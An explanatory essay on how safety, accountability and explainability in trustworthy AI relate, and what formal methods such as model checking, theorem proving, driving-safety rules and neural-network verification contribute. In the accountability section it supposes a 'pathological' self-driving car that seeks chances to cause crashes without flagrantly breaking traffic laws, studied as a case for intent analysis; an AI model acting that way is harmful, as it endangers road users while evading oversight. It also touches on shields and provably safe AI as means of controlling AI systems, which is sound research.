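# Safety, accountability and explainability in trustworthy AI: how the three requirements relate and what formal methods add

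## The three requirements and the basics of formal methods

Trustworthy AI usually means artificial intelligence that people have good reason to rely on. Governments, standards bodies and computer scientists have listed what such a system needs, and three requirements recur: the system should do no harm (safety), someone should answer for what it does (accountability), and people should be able to get reasons for its decisions (explainability).

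Formal methods are techniques for describing a system and its requirements in mathematical logic and checking whether the system meets those requirements. Engineers have used them for decades on microprocessors, communication protocols and aircraft software, mostly to find design errors and to prove that certain failures cannot happen. Researchers have more recently asked whether the same mathematics can help with accountability and explanation, and the answer is much less settled.

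### What the words mean

*AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) risk management framework, uses an international standard's definition of safety. A safe system does not, "under defined conditions", lead to a state that endangers human life, health, property or the environment. Nobody can promise safety under all conditions, so someone has to specify which conditions apply.

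Safety also has a narrower sense in formal methods, where a safety property is any requirement of the form "nothing bad happens" and the engineer decides what counts as bad. "The printer never prints the same page twice" is a safety property, even though nobody gets hurt if it fails. A proof of a safety property therefore makes people safer only if the engineer chose to rule out something that could harm them.

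Accountability is a relation in which one party must explain its conduct to another, which can judge the explanation and impose consequences. The OECD's AI principle *Accountability (Principle 1.5)* distinguishes accountability from responsibility and liability, which people often treat as synonyms, but acknowledges that the meanings of all three words vary between languages and cultures. Responsibility can refer to a causal link between an actor and an outcome. Liability means adverse legal consequences. The OECD describes accountability as an expectation that guides what people and organisations do and allows them to explain their reasons.

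Suppose two cars collide at a crossing because both traffic lights showed green. The programmer whose mistake let that happen is responsible in the causal sense. The city's traffic department may have to explain itself to an inspector. A court may order someone else to pay, perhaps the firm that sold the lights.

Jeannette Wing's *Trustworthy AI* (2021) explains accountability with the question "Who or what is responsible for the system's outcome?" Under the OECD's definitions, this is a question about responsibility. The word "what" also allows answers such as "the camera" or "line 40 of the program", which can cause an accident but cannot answer to an inspector for it.

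A system is explainable if someone can give reasons for its decisions that a person can understand. Transparency concerns access to information about the system. A company could be very transparent by publishing the billions of numbers inside its neural network, but a rejected loan applicant would still not know why they were rejected. The company could instead keep its program secret and correctly tell the applicant that the application failed on income alone.

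The standard texts separate these terms differently. For NIST, transparency covers "what happened", explainability covers "how" the system reached a decision, and interpretability covers "why" it did and what the decision means for the user. Wing places "how" under transparency and treats explainability and interpretability as one item, a justification that a human can understand. The broad definition given above covers both explainability and interpretability in NIST's sense. Comparing claims about "explainable" systems therefore requires checking which question each explanation is meant to answer.

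### Where the three stand on the standard lists

The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) are the work of an expert group that the Commission appointed. They set seven requirements:

- human agency and oversight
- technical robustness and safety
- privacy and data governance
- transparency
- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness
- societal and environmental well-being
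- accountability

The list groups safety with robustness, and the description of that entry includes a fallback plan in case something goes wrong. Explainability is part of transparency, which requires developers to explain decisions in a way suited to the person concerned. Accountability is a separate entry that includes auditability (outsiders can assess the algorithms, data and design) and redress for people the system has unfairly harmed.

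NIST also lists seven characteristics: validity and reliability; safety; security and resilience; accountability and transparency; explainability and interpretability; privacy protection; and fairness, which includes managing harmful bias. Here explainability is listed separately from transparency, while accountability is grouped with it because accountability "presupposes transparency". NIST's diagram shows validity and reliability as the base for the other characteristics, and accountability and transparency as a vertical box alongside because they bear on all the others. NIST is now revising the framework.

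Wing's longer list starts with six properties from two decades of work on ordinary computing: reliability, safety, security, privacy, availability and usability. For AI, Wing adds accuracy, robustness, fairness, accountability, transparency, explainability and ethical use, plus "others, yet to be identified". Safety therefore has a long engineering tradition behind it, while accountability and explainability joined the list with AI. This partly explains why the mathematics for safety is much more developed.

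The lists differ in how many requirements they include and how they group them. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025), a doctoral thesis on formal methods for autonomous systems, notes that there is no consensus on what makes AI trustworthy or who gets to define it. The thesis treats the European list as a description of what a system needs, and formal methods as a popular answer to how engineers might meet those needs.

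### Specifying a system and checking it

Wing's *A Specifier's Introduction to Formal Methods* defines a method as formal if it has a sound mathematical basis, which a formal specification language typically provides. A specification is a requirement written precisely enough for a machine to check. Writing one is useful even before anyone proves anything. Clarke and Wing's *Formal Methods* (1996) describes a telephone-protocol project at AT&T between 1989 and 1992, in which five engineers translated 145 requirements into logic. About 55 per cent of the original design requirements were logically inconsistent. Checking the design also exposed 112 errors.

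Verification means proving that a formal model, a mathematical description of the system and its surroundings, meets its specification in every case the model covers. Wing writes this as

M ⊨ P

where M is the model, P is the property, and the symbol between them reads "satisfies".

The crossing with its two traffic lights is small enough to work through in full. Call the lights north–south and east–west. A separate program runs each one, and each light is in one of three states: red, ready (about to change) or green. Both start red, either program may take the next step at any moment, and the rules are these:

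- A red light may become ready if the other light is not green.
- A ready light turns green.
- A green light turns red.

These rules are M. For P, the obvious requirement is that the lights are never green together. Engineers write such requirements in temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. With G for "always", ¬ for "not" and ∧ for "and", the property is

G ¬(green₁ ∧ green₂)

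*Turing Lecture*, by Emerson, Clarke and Sifakis, gives a formula of the same form for two programs that must never enter a critical section of code at the same time. The three shared the 2007 Turing Award for inventing model checking, which automatically determines whether M satisfies P.

A model checker searches every state the system can reach. Two lights with three states each make nine combinations, so the search is short, and in this case it finds an error. Starting with both lights red, the north–south light checks that the east–west light is not green and becomes ready. The east–west light then makes the same check and also becomes ready, because the north–south light is not yet green. Both lights then turn green, one after the other.

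That four-step run is a counterexample, which is a run or input that a verifier has found to break the specification. It shows the engineer that something is wrong and gives the exact order of events. In the lecture, Clarke calls counterexamples invaluable for debugging and notes that some people use model checking only for them.

The repair here is to change the first rule so that a red light may become ready only if the other light is red. The checker then finds five reachable states: both lights red, either light ready with the other red, and either light green with the other red. No reachable state has both lights green, so M ⊨ P.

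A box that kept both lights red forever would also satisfy this formula. To rule it out, the engineer needs a liveness property ("something good eventually happens"), such as the requirement that a red light always eventually turns green. The repaired rules fail this requirement because they allow the north–south light to repeat its cycle endlessly while the east–west light stays red. The model checker would return that loop as its counterexample.

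The computation needed to search every state grows quickly as a system gains components. If each of *n* components has *m* states, the system may have *mⁿ*, so twenty lights of this kind have about 3.5 billion combinations. Specialists call this the state explosion problem, and much of the work on model checking has gone into ways around it, such as storing huge sets of states as compact formulas. Clarke and Wing report that by the mid-1990s model checkers had handled systems with 10¹²⁰ reachable states.

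Theorem proving instead expresses both the system and the property as logical formulas and derives the property from axioms by rules of inference. For the repaired crossing, the proof rules out two greens by showing that at least one light is red at the start and after every change. Both lights start red. A light leaves red only when the other is red, so one red light remains. When a light turns from ready to green, the other must already be red and doesn't change. Turning from green to red only adds another red light.

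The argument never lists the states. With a small change (a light may leave red only if all the others are red), it covers any number of lights, because theorem proving can deal with infinitely many cases at once. A person or a program may find the proof, and a machine then checks every step. This checking can catch errors. In 1995 engineers formalised an informal proof that the division routine of an AMD processor was correct. Clarke and Wing recount that this uncovered gaps and mistakes in the proof, although the routine itself was right. A year later, another researcher did the same for the square-root routine and found bugs in the routine itself.

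### Adding the environment and the data

The proof about the lights says nothing yet about cars. "No two cars from crossing directions are ever in the junction together" is closer to what the city wants, and it doesn't follow from the behaviour of the lights. It also depends on drivers stopping at red, and on cars clearing the junction before the other light turns green. Wing adds a term for this:

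E, M ⊨ P

E describes the environment, and each condition in that description is an environment assumption. For a self-driving car, M is the car and E includes the roads, the other traffic and the pedestrians. If E includes the assumption that drivers stop at red lights and a driver runs one, the theorem about the crossing is still true, but it no longer applies.

The model needs the same scrutiny. The repaired rules treat "check the other light" and "become ready" as a single step. If the real hardware does them one after the other, each light can find the other red before either becomes ready, and the old fault returns. Specialists use the term "trusted base" for everything that must be right before anyone can rely on a proof, including the definitions, the model and the program that checks the proof.

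Machine learning brings a further difficulty. Suppose the city adds a camera and a neural network that spots waiting cyclists. No programmer wrote down rules for what a cyclist looks like; the network extracted them from example images, and the city wants it to work on images that nobody has taken yet. An ordinary proof covers all inputs, but a proof over all possible images would be hopeless, and beside the point, since most possible images are meaningless noise. Wing therefore proposes a third form:

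D, M ⊨ P

Here M is the learned model and D describes the data on which the property should hold. D might be a probability distribution or a random process that generates inputs. P also differs, since it may be a statement about probabilities (the network misses at most one cyclist in a thousand) or about continuous quantities. A common robustness property requires the network's answer for an image to stay the same under every change to the image smaller than some fixed size.

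The symbol in the middle must then represent different mathematics. Wing (2025), in a lecture also titled *Trustworthy AI*, names probabilistic logics and interval analysis as candidates. Interval analysis passes ranges of values through a network instead of single numbers. For example, if *x* and *y* both lie between 0 and 1, then 2*x* − *y* lies between −1 and 2. A unit that computes max(0, 2*x* − *y*) therefore has an output between 0 and 2, and this one calculation covers all of the infinitely many possible inputs.

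D is also the weak point, because describing unseen data requires assumptions, and these may be the same ones used to build the model. Wing acknowledges this circularity and suggests either checking D separately with statistical tools or starting with a description small enough for people to inspect and refining it step by step. Both approaches still require trusting an unproven description of the world.

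### Testing

Testing means running a system on chosen cases and checking the results. Engineers gain confidence in most software this way. Dijkstra (1970) gave the classic statement of its weakness in *Notes on Structured Programming*: tests can serve "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence".

The remark closes an argument about a piece of hardware. Dijkstra's university had a computer with a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit numbers, which allows 2⁵⁴ different multiplications. At some tens of microseconds each, trying them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. Any feasible set of tests was a negligible sample, and whole classes of critical cases might lie outside it. (Hardware has since caught up with the example. At a billion multiplications a second the job takes about seven months. But for the 64-bit numbers now standard, the same machine would need about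 10²² years.)

Dijkstra concluded that engineers who treat a mechanism as a black box can only sample its behaviour, and that they should reason from its internal structure instead. The need for this grows with the size of the program. If a program has *N* parts and each is right with probability *p*, the whole is right with a probability of roughly *pᴺ*. For a thousand parts, each 99 per cent likely to be right, that is about 4 in 100,000.

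The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that testing every input of a function can prove it correct if the number of inputs is finite. The claim that testing can "never" show the absence of bugs is therefore a little too strong. A model checker does something close to this exhaustive testing with the states of a model.

Testing a sample of runs can miss a fault like the one in the crossing. Both lights turn green only if the second light makes its check in the brief gap between the first light's check and its change to green. If that happens, say, once in 30,000 one-minute cycles, a week of continuous testing has less than a one-in-three chance of catching it. In a real case from 1996, a verification team at Bell Labs offered to examine a data-link circuit that its designers considered almost finished. Clarke and Wing report that within five hours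 the team had specified six properties and verified five. The sixth failed because of a bug that many hours of simulation had missed and that would probably have caused lost transmissions.

Unlike proofs, tests exercise the real system, including its wiring. Clarke and Wing themselves say that using formal methods does not guarantee correctness in advance.

### Four views of how the requirements relate

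Safety can easily serve as P, but the other two requirements fit less well. Wing's examples of P for a learned model are safety, robustness, privacy and fairness, and don't include accountability or explainability. Wing also allows that some properties, such as transparency, may never be formalizable.

Researchers hold four views on how the requirements fit together. Some think one formal model can serve all three, since engineers can use the model on which they prove safety to investigate what caused a failure and why the system decided as it did. Others want safety proved or enforced before anything else. A third group puts accountability first and values proofs and explanations because they help people answer to others. A fourth group expects testing to remain the main evidence for AI systems, with proof limited to the parts that people can specify.

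## The view that one formal model can serve all three

Building a formal model of a self-driving car takes a lot of work, so it would help if the model used to prove safety could also serve accountability and explanation. The model describes runs that never happened, which an investigator needs after a crash to work out what would have prevented it.

### From trust to computation

Winikoff (2018) gave an early form of the grouping in *Towards Trusting Autonomous Systems*. The paper proposes three prerequisites for people to appropriately trust software that acts without waiting for human approval, meaning that they trust only the systems that deserve it. People need recourse, which is a way to get compensation if the system harms them. They need explanations of why the system made a particular decision. And they need verification and validation to assure them that the system has certain key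 properties in all situations.

These prerequisites support one another. Even a carefully verified system will sometimes fail, but recourse makes it reasonable to rely on it anyway. A claim for compensation needs evidence of what went wrong, and an explanation can supply part of that evidence. Verifying the system's decision-making separately from its sensors can show whether it made a bad decision deliberately or because it lacked information. Winikoff also discusses programming agents in terms of explicit beliefs, goals and plans. This begins to suggest a shared model, since people already explain each other's behaviour in those terms and verification researchers had recommended the same style of programming for their own purposes.

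The evidence was thin. Winikoff cites work by Teach and Shortliffe in which physicians thought the ability to explain advice was a computer adviser's most important attribute and didn't expect perfect accuracy. But they were experts judging advice, which is a different situation from a pedestrian judging a car, and the 2018 paper doesn't cover systems that learn and change over time. In an article for The Conversation, Winikoff gave a slightly different list (explanation, recourse and human values, with verification as a part of certification) and called its items "effectively educated guesses", because nobody had yet run the experiments.

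In the conference talk *Formal Methods for Trusted AI*, Könighofer (2023) matched each requirement with a technique. For safety, the talk proposed shields, which override an agent's action when it could break a safety specification. For accountability, it proposed tools that analyse an agent's decisions and assign responsibility. For explainability, it proposed learned automata, compact models inferred from observations, which people can use to understand the agent's decisions.

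The newer grouping suits formal methods better partly because it leaves out recourse, which formal methods can't provide. For Winikoff, recourse was a social arrangement, perhaps a court or an insurance fund like New Zealand's, which covers every resident and visitor for personal injury. How to set one up was a question for law and society. In Könighofer's version, accountability is something that a tool helps to compute. But calculating responsibility doesn't compensate a victim, and isn't needed for a fund to do so.

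### Knowing that and knowing why

Baier, Funke and colleagues (2021), in *From Verification to Causality-based Explications*, point out that model checking shows whether a system meets its specification, but usually not why. A failed check produces a counterexample, and a successful one can produce a certificate, which is a record of the proof that another program can check independently. Neither explains much, as the counterexample for the faulty traffic lights illustrates. It gives all four steps equal weight, so the engineer still has to find the fault.

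To find out why, Baier and colleagues look for actual causes. Roughly, an event is an actual cause of an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. The standard definition, by Halpern and Pearl, adds conditions and exists in several versions. Formal models suit such questions because an engineer can change one thing in the model, keep the rest fixed and rerun the check.

Verification researchers were already testing which details of a model matter before anyone connected this practice with theories of causation. After proving that a system has some property, engineers may worry that part of the design played no role in the proof. A technique called coverage flips one detail of the model, such as whether a light counts as green in a particular state, and repeats the check. If the property now fails, that detail mattered. Baier and colleagues explain that coverage is a special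 case of Halpern and Pearl's definition of a cause. Researchers have used the same technique on counterexamples, flipping details of a failing run to find the ones most relevant to the failure. The best technical argument for sharing a model is that, with modest changes, the tools that check whether a system is safe can also look for the cause of a failure.

Explanation fits into a single formal model most easily when people can read the agent's program. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) describes a robot controlled by an agent with explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. A model checker exhaustively checks the code the agent will run, using a temporal logic extended with operators such as "the agent believes". The paper suggests translating the verified properties into ordinary language, so that people without training in formal methods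 can compare them with what they wanted from the system.

One of its examples is that the agent will eventually believe it has reached its goal. A robot with a faulty position sensor could satisfy that property in the wrong room. The proof covers only the robot's reasoning, so engineers have to check its perception some other way.

### Two cars on a straight road

A neural network has no list of beliefs and goals to read, so a learned planner is a harder test for the shared-model view. Suppose a car with such a planner follows another car along a single lane, both at 20 m/s (72 km/h). The planner has let the gap shrink to 30 m when the lead car brakes hard.

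In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, a company that develops driving systems, proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules for situations like this. RSS is a mathematical interpretation of the duty of care in tort law, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. No car can avoid every crash, since one that is boxed in on a busy highway can do nothing if a neighbouring car swerves into it. RSS is therefore meant to ensure only that the car never causes a crash. The three researchers also wanted a model that people could interpret, because "if an autonomous vehicle kills someone, we need to know the reason". They thus designed RSS from the start with safety, accountability and explainability in mind.

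The rule for following another car considers the worst case that its assumptions allow. The lead car, travelling at speed *w*, brakes at the maximum rate *B*. The follower, at speed *v*, takes a time *ρ* to react and accelerates at rate *a* while doing so. It then brakes at *b*, the gentlest braking the rule permits. While reacting, the follower covers *vρ* + ½*aρ*² and reaches a speed of *v* + *aρ*. Stopping from a speed *s* at a constant deceleration *b* takes a distance of *s*²/(2*b*). The gap is at its smallest either at the start or when both cars have stopped, so it's enough to compare where they stop. The safe gap is

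*d* = *vρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v* + *aρ*)²/(2*b*) − *w*²/(2*B*)

or zero if the formula gives a negative number.

With a reaction time of 0.5 seconds, acceleration of up to 2 m/s², own braking of at least 4 m/s² and lead braking of at most 8 m/s², this comes to

10 + 0.25 + 55.125 − 25 = 40.375

or about 40.4 m.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a following car that obeys the rule will never hit the car in front, if the assumptions hold. Before any crash, the gap must first fall below the safe distance. At that moment it is still just long enough for the worst case, so a following car that reacts and brakes as required either stops in time or gets back to a safe gap. The same argument applies each time the gap gets too short throughout the journey.

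Our follower, 30 m behind, has no such protection. If an engineer uses a verifier to check whether the cars can ever touch, the verifier returns a counterexample in which the lead car stops after 25 m. The follower then has 55 m in which to stop but needs 65.4 m. It hits the stationary lead car at roughly 9 m/s, about 3.5 seconds after the braking began.

Suppose the real crash happened in exactly this way. An investigator can now use the same formulas to see what would have prevented it. Here are three changes, each made on its own:

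| Change | Distance the follower needs | Distance available | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.4 m | 30 + 25 = 55 m | Crash |
| Gap of 41 m | 65.4 m | 41 + 25 = 66 m | Stops with 0.6 m to spare |
| Follower brakes at 8 m/s² | 37.8 m | 30 + 25 = 55 m | Stops with 17.2 m to spare |
| Lead car brakes at 4 m/s² | 65.4 m | 30 + 50 = 80 m | Stops with 14.6 m to spare |

The short gap, the follower's gentle braking and the lead car's hard braking all caused the crash, in the sense that removing any one of them would have prevented it. Only the short gap involved breaking a rule, because the follower carried on at 20 m/s after the gap had fallen below 40.4 m, when RSS required it to brake. The lead car was allowed to brake at 8 m/s², and the follower, once it braked, did so at the required minimum.

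RSS includes a common-sense rule that a driver who can avoid an accident without causing another must do so. The formal version of this rule does not cover the gentle braking, because it applies only when the other car has failed to respond properly, and the lead car did nothing wrong.

Fault also depends on how the gap became so short. If the lead car had swung in from the next lane a second earlier, RSS would treat this as a cut-in, and the lead car would have had the duty to stop moving sideways. The positions and speeds at the moment of braking would be the same in both cases, so a model that begins at that moment is enough to identify the causes of the crash but not to determine who was at fault.

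Even with the full history, fault for the same crash with the same causes depends on the numbers in the rule, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set. They note that a robotic car could have a higher required braking rate than a human driver. If regulators set that minimum at 8 m/s², the safe gap falls to 12.8 m, so the 30 m gap is legal and the follower is at fault for braking too gently. If they instead leave the follower's minimum at 4 m/s² and also cap the lead car's braking at 4 m/s², the safe gap is 15.4 m and the lead car is at fault for braking too hard. No sensible regulator would set that cap, since drivers sometimes need to brake hard.

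### Criticism of the driving rules

*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) describes a machine-checked proof, in the theorem prover KeYmaera X, that cars obeying the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) rule for following another car do not collide along the direction of the lane. The project then turned the model into Python code by steps that preserve the proof, and used simulations to look for differences between the code's behaviour and the model. Researchers are still building on RSS. For example, *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) adapts it to driving functions that run outside the car.

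Most objections concern the formula's inputs and the conclusions people draw from it. A following car can't measure how hard the car in front can brake, and its own braking depends on the road surface and slope. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) finds that this variability makes it hard to guarantee safety without making the car drive too cautiously to be useful. If the lead car could stop instantly, the follower in our example would have to stay 65.4 m back. The paper considers choosing parameters for a narrow set of operating conditions, but the car may misidentify the conditions it is in. The guarantee then holds only with some probability, which can't be derived from the proof.

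A different complaint, made in *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), is that RSS uses equations of motion to express what are really obligations and permissions, namely that drivers must avoid aggressive driving and may drive assertively. Without a logical version of these rules, nobody can derive what follows from them. The paper therefore restates them in deontic logic, which has operators for "must" and "may". This matters for the shared-model view because accountability depends on what a driver was obliged to do, and equations of motion give only distances and speeds.

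RSS can also assign blame to the wrong driver. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) warns that this can happen when a car helps other road users by departing from the prescribed response. For example, a following driver might brake at 3 m/s² instead of the required 4 because a lorry is close behind. Even if everyone stops safely, that driver has broken the rule.

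Some of this is deliberate. The duties in RSS apply to one pair of cars at a time, which keeps the calculations fast and allows the proof by induction. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues explain that if a lead car also had to speed up when someone approached quickly from behind, a car in the middle of a queue might have to brake and accelerate at once. Resolving that conflict would mean considering all the cars together and using a different method of proof. So what drivers owe each other under RSS depends partly on what is convenient to prove. That is reasonable for a safety rule, but a court would want a better reason for holding someone responsible.

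### Three questions about one crash

The verifier asks about every run of the two cars that the model allows, while the investigator asks about one run and a few variations on it. A passenger might ask why the planner stayed at 20 m/s with only 30 m to spare. The two-car model can't be used to answer that because it doesn't contain the planner. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues deliberately made RSS independent of how a car's software works. This is a strength for safety because one proof covers every planner that obeys the rules. To explain a decision, engineers would have to add the neural network to the model, or a simpler automaton learned from its behaviour, and the larger model would be much harder to check.

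The investigator may also need a different description of the environment. The safety proof assumes that the lead driver might brake at 8 m/s² at any moment, regardless of how often real drivers do this, but that frequency matters a great deal to anyone judging whether the planner took a reasonable risk.

Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, built a model of that second kind for a car that hits a pedestrian at a crosswalk. The road is slippery, and a parked truck blocks the view. At each step the car brakes, accelerates or coasts, and the model assigns probabilities to what happens next. It has about 120,000 states. A probabilistic model checker computes the highest and lowest chances of a collision that any reasonable way of driving could produce from each state, *P*max and *P*min. The actual planner's chance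 *P* lies somewhere between them, and the researchers define its "intention quotient" as

(*P* − *P*min) / (*P*max − *P*min)

A value near 1 means the car drove almost as it would have if hitting the pedestrian had been its goal. The difference *P*max − *P*min measures how much influence the car had over the outcome.

On the recorded run the average quotient was 0.73, but the average influence was only 0.18, well below the researchers' threshold of 0.5. They therefore varied the slipperiness, the visibility and the pedestrian's caution to create similar scenarios. Over 21 runs, including the original, the quotient rose to 0.84 and the influence to about 0.50, which counted as evidence of intent. A second planner in the same scene scored 0.53, and the result was still inconclusive after 100 runs. A third scored 0.14, which counts as evidence of no intent.

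This supports the shared-model view, because the researchers used a standard verification tool for an investigator's task. But the first planner's influence barely reached a threshold that they had chosen themselves, and a slightly higher threshold would have changed the finding to "not enough evidence". The method also needs the planner as a table of states and actions, so a neural network would first have to be converted into that form.

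*'Put the Car on the Stand'* (Judson, Elacqua and colleagues, 2023) shows how an explanation can be correct without settling accountability. In its example, a self-driving car enters a junction without right of way and collides with a car that is signalling a turn but goes straight. The self-driving car might be reasonable (it relies on the signal), impatient (it doesn't care about the risk) or pathological (it looks for chances to cause a crash without flagrantly breaking traffic laws). For both the reasonable car and the pathological car, a plain-language explanation would be that going straight probably wouldn't cause a crash and would bring the car closer to its goal.

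Two what-if questions distinguish the cars. The first is whether a different turn signal could have made the car wait, which is true only of the reasonable car. The second is whether the car would have waited if it had arrived first and the other car had not been signalling. Only the pathological car would have, perhaps to lure the other car into its path. An automated solver answers such questions from a logical translation of the car's program, covering whole families of scenarios at once. A human investigator chooses the questions and judges how culpable the car's controller is.

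Judson and colleagues analyse the code that actually runs, and their second example shows why. A program misclassifies a patient's health risk even though its decision tree is correct, because the surrounding code uses the tree wrongly. Analysing a model of the tree alone would not have revealed the cause.

Könighofer worked on both of these studies, and neither uses a single model for safety, accountability and explanation. Cano Córdoba's thesis comes closer, with a general framework in which an agent and its environment take turns. But its deterministic shields use games in which the environment is an opponent, while its analysis of intention uses a model in which the environment behaves randomly. The framework lets researchers state definitions once for both, but engineers still have to build each model. The thesis also doesn't address who is responsible for harm or who should pay for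 it.

The wider field looks even more divided. In *Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning*, a systematic review published in February 2026, Newcomb and Ochoa selected 46 studies from 916 search results and sorted them into eight groups, including model checking and shielding. They excluded explainability from the review's scope, and they call research in the area fragmented. The exclusion suggests that people who work on proving machine learning safe can treat explanation as a subject for other researchers. This is weak evidence about the whole field, because it comes from one review, and the search terms included safety but not explanation or accountability, so the search was unlikely to find work that combines them.

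### When the model is wrong

Suppose the follower's brakes have worn, so that it can brake at only 3 m/s², while the model assumes at least 4 m/s². The model still gives a safe gap of 40.4 m, but the true figure is 58.8 m. A proof that the car is safe at 41 m no longer applies. An investigator of the crash at 30 m would wrongly conclude from the model that a 41 m gap would have prevented it. If the car's maker explained that the planner kept its speed at 41 m because it had room to stop, that explanation would also be false. The three answers agree, which might reassure a regulator, but they agree only because they rest on the same wrong braking figure.

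Cano Córdoba and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a correct model of everything relevant to the crash, and that often no such model is available. They hope that realistic simulators and detailed digital copies of vehicles will help.

Sharing a model does make mistakes easier to fix. Once engineers correct the braking figure, they can rerun the proof, the causal analysis and the explanation without hunting for the same assumption in three separate tools. But someone has to notice the error first, and they can't do that from the model's own answers. They need outside evidence, such as a brake test or a recorded journey that the model rules out.

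## The view that safety must be proved or enforced first

On the safety-first view, people who build AI systems must first make serious harm impossible, or at least prove a limit on how likely it is. Engineers can discover a wrong braking figure with a brake test, instead of leaving an investigator to discover it after a crash. Working out the cause of a crash, deciding who must answer for it and explaining the car's decision may all help to prevent another one, but they can't bring back anyone who was killed.

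The argument gets stronger as the possible harm grows. A court can order a company to compensate an injured pedestrian, but no company could pay for a catastrophe. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (2025) considers the extreme case of an AI far more capable than people, where any failure of the safety mechanisms could affect all of humanity. The paper borrows from cybersecurity the rule that engineers need methods that give strict or probabilistic guarantees, such as formal methods, when failure would be catastrophic.

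Its example is NASA, which spends about $30 million a year on a 400,000-line program to keep it to 0.01 bugs per thousand lines, or roughly four bugs. At the 15 to 50 bugs per thousand lines typical of professional code, the same program would have 6,000 to 20,000. These figures show how much an organisation will pay to prevent failures, but they don't separate the effect of formal methods from that of NASA's other precautions. NASA has still lost missions worth hundreds of millions of dollars to software problems.

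In *Position*, a 2025 paper whose subtitle calls formal methods "the Principled Foundation of Safe AI", Singh and Chawla argue that people distrust AI models because the models can misbehave and nobody clearly understands when, why or how they fail. They argue that formal methods can justify more trust than intuition, bug finding or benchmarks can. They want to use these methods to prove that a trained model is safe, to steer training towards safety, and to explain a model's inner workings reliably. They therefore value explanation too, but expect it to come from the same mathematics as the proof.

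*Provably safe systems* (2023) goes further in its subtitle, which calls such systems "the only path to controllable AGI". AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.

### Guarantees relative to a world model

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, sets out a general plan with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the outside world. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces an auditable certificate proving that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. In Wing's notation, E, M ⊨ P, the world model supplies E and the safety specification is P.

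Suppose an AI system controls the gates of a dam. The world model would contain the water levels that each gate setting could produce, given the rain that might fall upstream. The specification might require the river below the dam to stay under four metres. The certificate would prove that no setting the system could choose would break this limit, for any rainfall in the model.

The paper suggests training a second AI system to find that proof, first on existing theorems and then on its own successful proofs. Nobody would have to trust this system, because a much simpler program can check each proof.

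A single proof about a whole dam would be unmanageable, so the plan relies on compositional reasoning, splitting the main requirement into smaller ones for individual components. For the dam, the smaller requirements might be that the level sensor is accurate to within five centimetres, that the gates move within two minutes, and that the controller keeps the river low enough if the first two hold. This is harder if the dam also has a neural network that looks for boats in camera images, because nobody can define a boat in terms of pixels. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* acknowledges that some AI components have no formal specification, and that engineers would have to verify the whole system without a specification for every part. It also calls for combining proofs made during design with checks made while the system runs.

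Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder of high-risk research, set up a programme called Safeguarded AI to develop this approach and chose Dalrymple to direct it.

Nobody has built a complete system of this kind for a general-purpose AI. But researchers have spent years on two of the techniques it would need. They can verify some trained neural networks before use and override an agent's dangerous actions during use.

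### How to verify a neural network

Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Provable guarantees for data-driven policy synthesis*, shows a picture of a red traffic light that a neural network classifies as green after a change to a single pixel. Most work on neural-network verification tries to rule out such failures by proving the robustness property mentioned earlier. For an image *x* and any altered version *x*′, the property is:

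if no pixel of *x*′ differs from the same pixel of *x* by more than *ε*, then *f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*)

Here *f* is the network and *ε* is the largest change the engineer wants to allow for.

A toy version of the cyclist camera shows how a proof works. The network takes the brightness of two pixels, *x* and *y*, each between 0 and 1. It has two neurons with the common activation function ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero:

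*a* = max(0, *x* − *y*)

*b* = max(0, *y* − *x*)

output = 1 − *a* − *b*

The network reports a cyclist if the output is above zero. In the original image both pixels are 0.5, so the output is 1 and the network reports a cyclist.

If each pixel can change by up to 0.2, both pixels lie between 0.3 and 0.7, so *x* − *y* and *y* − *x* each lie between −0.4 and 0.4. After the ReLU, *a* and *b* lie between 0 and 0.4, and the output is at least 1 − 0.4 − 0.4 = 0.2. This is above zero, so the network classifies every image in the range as showing a cyclist.

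With changes of up to 0.3, the same calculation can't rule out a negative output. The differences can now reach 0.6, so the lower bound on the output is 1 − 0.6 − 0.6 = −0.2. This bound is loose because the calculation allows *a* and *b* to reach 0.6 at the same time, which would require each pixel to be brighter than the other. The negative bound therefore doesn't mean that any image produces a negative output.

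The verifier can fix this by branching, which means splitting the problem into cases:

- If *x* is at least as large as *y*, then *b* is 0 and *a* is at most 0.6, so the output is at least 0.4.
- If *x* is smaller than *y*, then *a* is 0 and *b* is at most 0.6, so the output is again at least 0.4.

The two cases cover every image, which completes the proof. If changes of up to 0.5 are allowed, no amount of branching can produce a proof, because the image with *x* = 1 and *y* = 0 is a counterexample. The network outputs exactly 0 for it and misses the cyclist.

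Branching may double the number of cases for every neuron whose input could fall on either side of zero, so 300 such neurons could produce about 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases. The general problem is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast on every network.

Better bounds reduce the need to branch. The difference *z* = *x* − *y* lies between −0.6 and 0.6 when the pixels can change by 0.3. Over that range, max(0, *z*) never rises above the line 0.5*z* + 0.3. The other neuron receives −*z*, so it never rises above −0.5*z* + 0.3. When the verifier adds the two lines, *z* cancels and leaves *a* + *b* ≤ 0.6. This proves that the output is at least 0.4 without splitting into cases. The lines preserve both neurons' dependence on the same *z*, which plain intervals discard.

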